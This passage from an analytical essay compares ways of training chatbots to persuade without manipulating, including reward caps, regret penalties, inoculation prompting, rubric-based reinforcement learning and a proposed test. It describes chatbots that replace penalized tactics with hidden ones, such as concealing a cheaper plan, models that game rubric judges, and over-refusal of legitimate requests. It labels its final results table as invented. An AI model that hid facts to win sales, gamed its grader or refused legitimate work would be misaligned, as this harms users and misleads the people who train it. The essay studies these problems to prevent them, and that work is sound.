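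If influence earns no reward, penalizing one tactic creates little pressure towards another. OpenAI has made a similar public commitment in its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company intends to optimize responses for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them. That would rule out a reward for renewals, but not necessarily one for approval.

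A company that wants sales could instead cap the reward each message can earn. In the earlier worked example, with β at 0.1 and a penalty on fear appeals, selective facts made up 89% of messages because they earned 0.9 and balanced arguments only 0.5. A cap of 0.7 would reduce selective facts to 51%. A cap of 0.5 would make both kinds of message earn the same and reduce selective facts to 12.5%. The penalty would still be necessary, because with the 0.5 cap alone, fear appeals would stay at their starting share of 20%.

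The cap works best at the level an honest message can reach, which is hard to know in advance. It is also awkward to apply to renewals, because each customer either renews or doesn't. Reducing the reward for a renewal from 1 to 0.5 would only halve the incentive. The developer would instead have to cap the renewal rate, for example by giving no extra reward beyond 45 renewals per 100 conversations. In the booking experiment, the honest message earned such poor ratings that a cap at its level would have removed almost all of the reward.

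No published experiment seems to have tested such a cap on persuasion. The cap shouldn't suppress legitimate speech directly, since it doesn't depend on a detector. But it would weaken the incentive to get better at honest persuasion. That drawback matters more to a charity that wants moving appeals than to a company that sends renewal notices.

### Penalizing effects instead of techniques

The house-showing experiment penalized false beliefs, whatever technique had produced them. A developer could also penalize choices that people later regret:

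$$r = R_{\text{outcome}} - \lambda_D D - \lambda_G G$$

$D$ is the measure of false beliefs from that experiment, and $G$ is 1 if the listener later regrets her choice and 0 if she doesn't. The two λs set the size of the penalties. This reward should avoid penalizing most legitimate emotional appeals. For example, someone who renews his health insurance after a frightening but accurate warning knows the true deadline and will probably be glad he renewed.

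Measuring regret doesn't catch manipulation that people never discover. Suppose the subscription chatbot tries each of three messages on 100 customers. The pressure message gets 60 renewals, and 20 customers regret renewing. The plain notice gets 45 renewals and 3 regrets. The message that hides the cheaper monthly plan gets 55 renewals, but only 8 customers find out and regret it. With $\lambda_G$ at 1 and no penalty on false beliefs, the average rewards are 0.40, 0.42 and 0.47. Training would favor hiding the cheaper plan, so manipulation would continue in a less noticeable form even though nobody had written a list of tactics.

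The belief term could correct this if someone thought to ask customers whether a cheaper plan exists. It is easy to choose which facts to ask about when a product has two plans, but much harder when the conversation is about whether to leave a job.

Regret may also take weeks to appear. A developer could train a model to predict it, but this risks paternalism. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage about a user who might regret sending an angry email. OpenAI wants its model to help such a user reflect, but not to treat its prediction "as a decision the user has already made". A penalty on predicted regret comes close to treating the prediction that way. It could teach a model to discourage any risky choice, including sensible ones such as starting a business. The chatbot could also learn to reduce reported regret by congratulating customers on their purchase.

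### Training on matched pairs

Another design trains the model on both honest and manipulative uses of the same tactic. In one example, a woman asks for a message to her brother about his insurance, which lapses on Friday, and the preferred reply stresses the deadline. In the other, the insurance lapses in March but she wants to say Friday, and the same message is the rejected reply. A model that always or never stressed deadlines would get one of the examples wrong, so it has to learn to use the facts in the prompt.

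The closest evidence comes from sycophancy research, where training models both to resist pressure and to update on evidence only partly removed the trade-off between the two. Training only one of these skills can weaken the other. When Ma and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B only to update on evidence, it gave in to pressure 11.7 percentage points more often on math problems. Similarly, a model trained only on examples of honest deadlines might become more willing to write false ones.

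The pairs also have to be difficult enough. The Model Spec usually illustrates a principle with an acceptable and an unacceptable reply, often to a prompt near a decision boundary. Mowshowitz complains that many examples in the October 2026 version have "overdetermined answers", so they don't teach what to do in hard cases. A pair contrasting a wildfire warning with a death threat would have the same fault. A discount that really ends on Friday but returns on Monday would be a better test.

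Matched pairs are a more promising remedy for excess suppression than for substitution. They can teach a model when a known tactic is legitimate, but someone still has to think of each tactic. They also work only if the prompt contains the relevant facts. If the sister doesn't say when the insurance lapses, the model can't distinguish the two cases.

### Changing the training context

With *inoculation prompting*, a developer asks for the unwanted behavior during training and removes the request afterwards. The developer would train the subscription chatbot with an instruction such as "use any pressure that gets the renewal", then remove the instruction before the chatbot talks to customers. Because the instruction already produces pressure, training should be less likely to make the chatbot pushy in general.

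*Recontextualization* is a related method. The model writes replies under a prompt that discourages manipulation, so most of them should be honest. It is then trained on those replies as if the prompt had permitted manipulation. If some manipulation gets through, the model may associate it with permission rather than with ordinary conversations. Neither method needs a list of tactics, because a prompt can refer to manipulation in general. This is an advantage against substitution if the model's concept of manipulation is broad enough.

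*Inoculation Prompting* (2025), by Wichers and colleagues, is one of two papers with that title that tested inoculation. It found that prompts that brought out more of the unwanted behavior before training tended to leave less of it afterwards. The paper's mathematical model also shows that the method can fail when little of what the AI learns under the special prompt carries over to ordinary prompts, because the desired behavior won't carry over either. The subscription chatbot might then lose its pressure tactics but also fail to learn clearer explanations.

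In the other paper, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Tan and colleagues warn that a model may keep the unwanted trait and show it only when something in the context triggers it. Inoculation can also affect unrelated traits. In one experiment, inoculating a model against writing in Spanish changed how much it learned to write in capital letters. Tan and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning, whereas the danger of substitution comes mainly from reinforcement learning.

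Later results are less encouraging. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites work where the method only partly protected against reward hacking during reinforcement learning. It also cites a finding that statements resembling the inoculation prompt can trigger misalignment even if they mean the opposite. If a company told a sales chatbot trained this way to "never use pressure to get the renewal," the instruction might bring the pressure back.

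### Teaching reasons or a general disposition

Anthropic and OpenAI both want their models to use judgment in cases that specific rules don't cover. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude may appeal to emotions "in ways that are accurate and relevant", but may not exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. This is close to the philosophical view that an emotional appeal can be legitimate if it fits the facts and matters to the decision. Claude is also not supposed to create false impressions through true statements or selective emphasis, which would cover the hidden monthly plan.

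Anthropic's guidance for Claude also guards against over-refusal. Its honesty rules apply only to what Claude sincerely asserts, so Claude can write a one-sided essay for a user without violating them. Whether Claude should help someone persuade a third person depends on the likely harm and Claude's broader values. Anthropic also tells Claude never to treat an unhelpful answer as automatically safe.

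Anthropic expects rules that Claude understands to generalize better than unexplained ones. A rule to always recommend professional help, for example, might teach Claude that it cares more about protecting itself than about helping. A penalty on every appeal to fear could teach a similar lesson.

OpenAI says in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgment when instructions don't explicitly cover a situation. One of the Spec's five values is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Mowshowitz thinks the Spec still consists of rules of action, while Claude's constitution emphasizes character.

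These are the companies' aims and reasons, not measurements of whether the approach works. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) concedes that Claude's outputs might not always match the document. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec and is testing new ways to teach its values. OpenAI also publishes tests of how well its models follow the Spec and believes the results show real improvement over time, but those results don't isolate the effect of teaching reasons.

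The refusal experiments by Kim and Kim are the closest measured evidence, and they give only partial support. These are the shares of harmless lookalike requests that Mistral 7B answered after training on different replies to harmful requests:

| Training reply to a harmful request | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|
| Stock refusal only | 55% |
| Stock refusal and reasons | 52% |
| Reasons only | 76% |
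| Reasons that name the harmful act | 84% |

Adding reasons to a stock refusal didn't help. As with Llama 3.1, most of the improvement came from removing the refusal. The model trained on reasons alone answered 4–6% of plainly harmful requests, compared with 0–1% for the model trained on refusals with reasons. The two were about equally resistant to attempts to get around their safety training.

The Old Bailey prosecutor, rewarded only for changing beliefs, showed that knowing a norm also doesn't guarantee following it. So a good disposition may not survive long training for sales unless the developer also changes the reward.

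### What a list does better

Anthropic acknowledges that judgment is less predictable, less transparent and harder to evaluate than clear rules. A developer can count how often a chatbot invents a deadline, and a business can check in advance whether the list forbids it.

Lists are also easier to contest than a general instruction to avoid manipulation. A firefighter who sees "appeals to fear" on a list can object that it covers evacuation warnings. OpenAI makes a similar case for explicit rules, arguing that if the only rule were to be helpful and safe, the model would decide where the boundaries lie and people would have no way to debate them. It adds that greater intelligence can't settle where the boundaries should be, because people disagree about values.

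This advantage depends on publication. Outsiders can't contest a list that exists only inside a company's training code.

A list can also work alongside other methods, such as the guidance and good demonstrations in the Old Bailey experiment. A short list of clear abuses, such as false deadlines and invented evidence, would keep much of the predictability without banning all appeals to fear or urgency.

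### Whether richer criteria escape the problem

Instead of a short list, a developer could write a *rubric*, a detailed set of grading criteria for each prompt. A judging model decides which criteria a reply meets, and the reward is their share of the total weight:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here $s_k$ is 1 if the reply meets criterion $k$, and $w_k$ is the criterion's weight. A rubric for renewal notices might reward giving the price, mentioning the monthly plan and avoiding false deadlines.

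Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model this way on medical and science questions. With a weak judge, the model increasingly earned credit it didn't deserve. Three stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of the newly credited criteria, by weight, early in the medical training and 65% by the end. Often the judge had given full credit to a reply that met only part of a criterion. An equivalent error would be giving a renewal notice full credit for stating the price when the criterion also required the end date. With a better judge, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 21%.

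The better judge couldn't make up for criteria missing from the rubric. When the three stronger models graded medical answers with the rubric, they chose the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, but without it they chose the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

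Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this happened because 90.2% of the rubric weight rewarded including something and only 8.6% rewarded avoiding faults. Listing what an answer should contain is easier than listing every way it can go wrong. A list of forbidden tactics contains only things to avoid, so this difficulty affects the whole list.

Requiring the chatbot to mention the monthly plan would fix one omission, but the chatbot could still bury the plan among thirty other facts. As rubric training continued, answers grew longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. In the political experiments, conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive. A rubric could therefore lead a sales chatbot to replace emotional pressure with an overwhelming amount of detail.

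The explanation based on rubric weights is still tentative, because the evidence is correlational and Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test whether adding more criteria about faults would help. The problem also varies by task. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), rubric training made medical consultation answers four times as long, and two judges who weren't given the rubric preferred the untrained model. For dialogue and writing, the same judges preferred the trained model.

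Several newer methods change the rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects before training, while *MetaRubric* (2026) revises criteria during training in response to the model's errors. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at each step, which makes it harder for a model to learn to satisfy one fixed rubric. Dropping criteria can't reveal a fault the rubric doesn't list, though revision can add a criterion for it after somebody notices it, much as the list of penalties grew in the counseling experiment.

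### A test for both effects

Researchers could look for substitution and excess suppression in the same model. They would train two copies of a chatbot to win renewals, with the same prompts and number of steps, and penalize listed tactics in only one copy. They might choose twelve tactics, penalize eight, and leave the other four out of both the penalty and the prompt. Afterwards, a judge not used in training would count how often each copy used each of the twelve tactics.

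The researchers would also ask listeners factual questions, such as whether a cheaper plan exists, before and after the conversation, and record how likely the listeners were to renew. If the penalized chatbot left listeners with less accurate beliefs than the other copy did, but used none of the twelve tactics more often, it might be misleading them in a way the list doesn't cover.

The last part would be a set of 200 legitimate requests, including the sister's message, a charity appeal and a letter asking for an apology. Each would have a manipulative version that differed in one important fact. Human readers who didn't know which model had written a reply would judge whether it did what was asked, including whether it kept the true deadline and the appropriate emotion. Both bland answers and refusals would count against the model.

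The numbers in this table are invented to show how the results could differ:

| Measure | No penalty | Substitution | Plain suppression | Excess suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations with a penalized tactic | 60% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Conversations with a held-back tactic | 20% | 45% | 20% | 12% |
| Customers who renew | 60% | 55% | 45% | 35% |
| Wrong answers to factual questions afterwards | 30% | 38% | 20% | 24% |
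| Legitimate requests done well | 90% | 89% | 89% | 60% |
| Manipulative twins declined or corrected | 30% | 55% | 80% | 85% |

Penalized tactics fall to 10% in all three penalized models, so a developer who counted only those tactics would think the models were equally good. Under substitution, held-back tactics rise by 25 points and listeners are wrong more often. Under plain suppression, held-back tactics stay the same and the chatbot still handles legitimate requests. Under excess suppression, the chatbot scores 30 points lower on legitimate requests and declines or corrects only slightly more manipulative requests than under plain suppression.

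A single model could show both effects. For example, it might use held-back tactics 40% of the time and fulfill only 65% of legitimate requests. If its use of held-back tactics instead fell to 5% while it still fulfilled 90% of legitimate requests, the penalty would have generalized as its designers hoped.

With 500 conversations per model, a rise from 20% to 45% would be about nine standard errors, and one from 20% to 25% just under two. Separate training runs can also produce different models, so researchers should repeat each condition several times. Mahmoud and colleagues could afford only one run per condition. Varying which tactics are held back would also help, because a model might generalize from false deadlines to false scarcity but not to hidden drawbacks.

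Simulated customers would make the training affordable, but the final test needs real people because a simulated customer may not respond to guilt or shame as a person would. The factual questions wouldn't detect this kind of pressure either, so at least one of the held-back tactics should be something like nagging, which can work without creating false beliefs.
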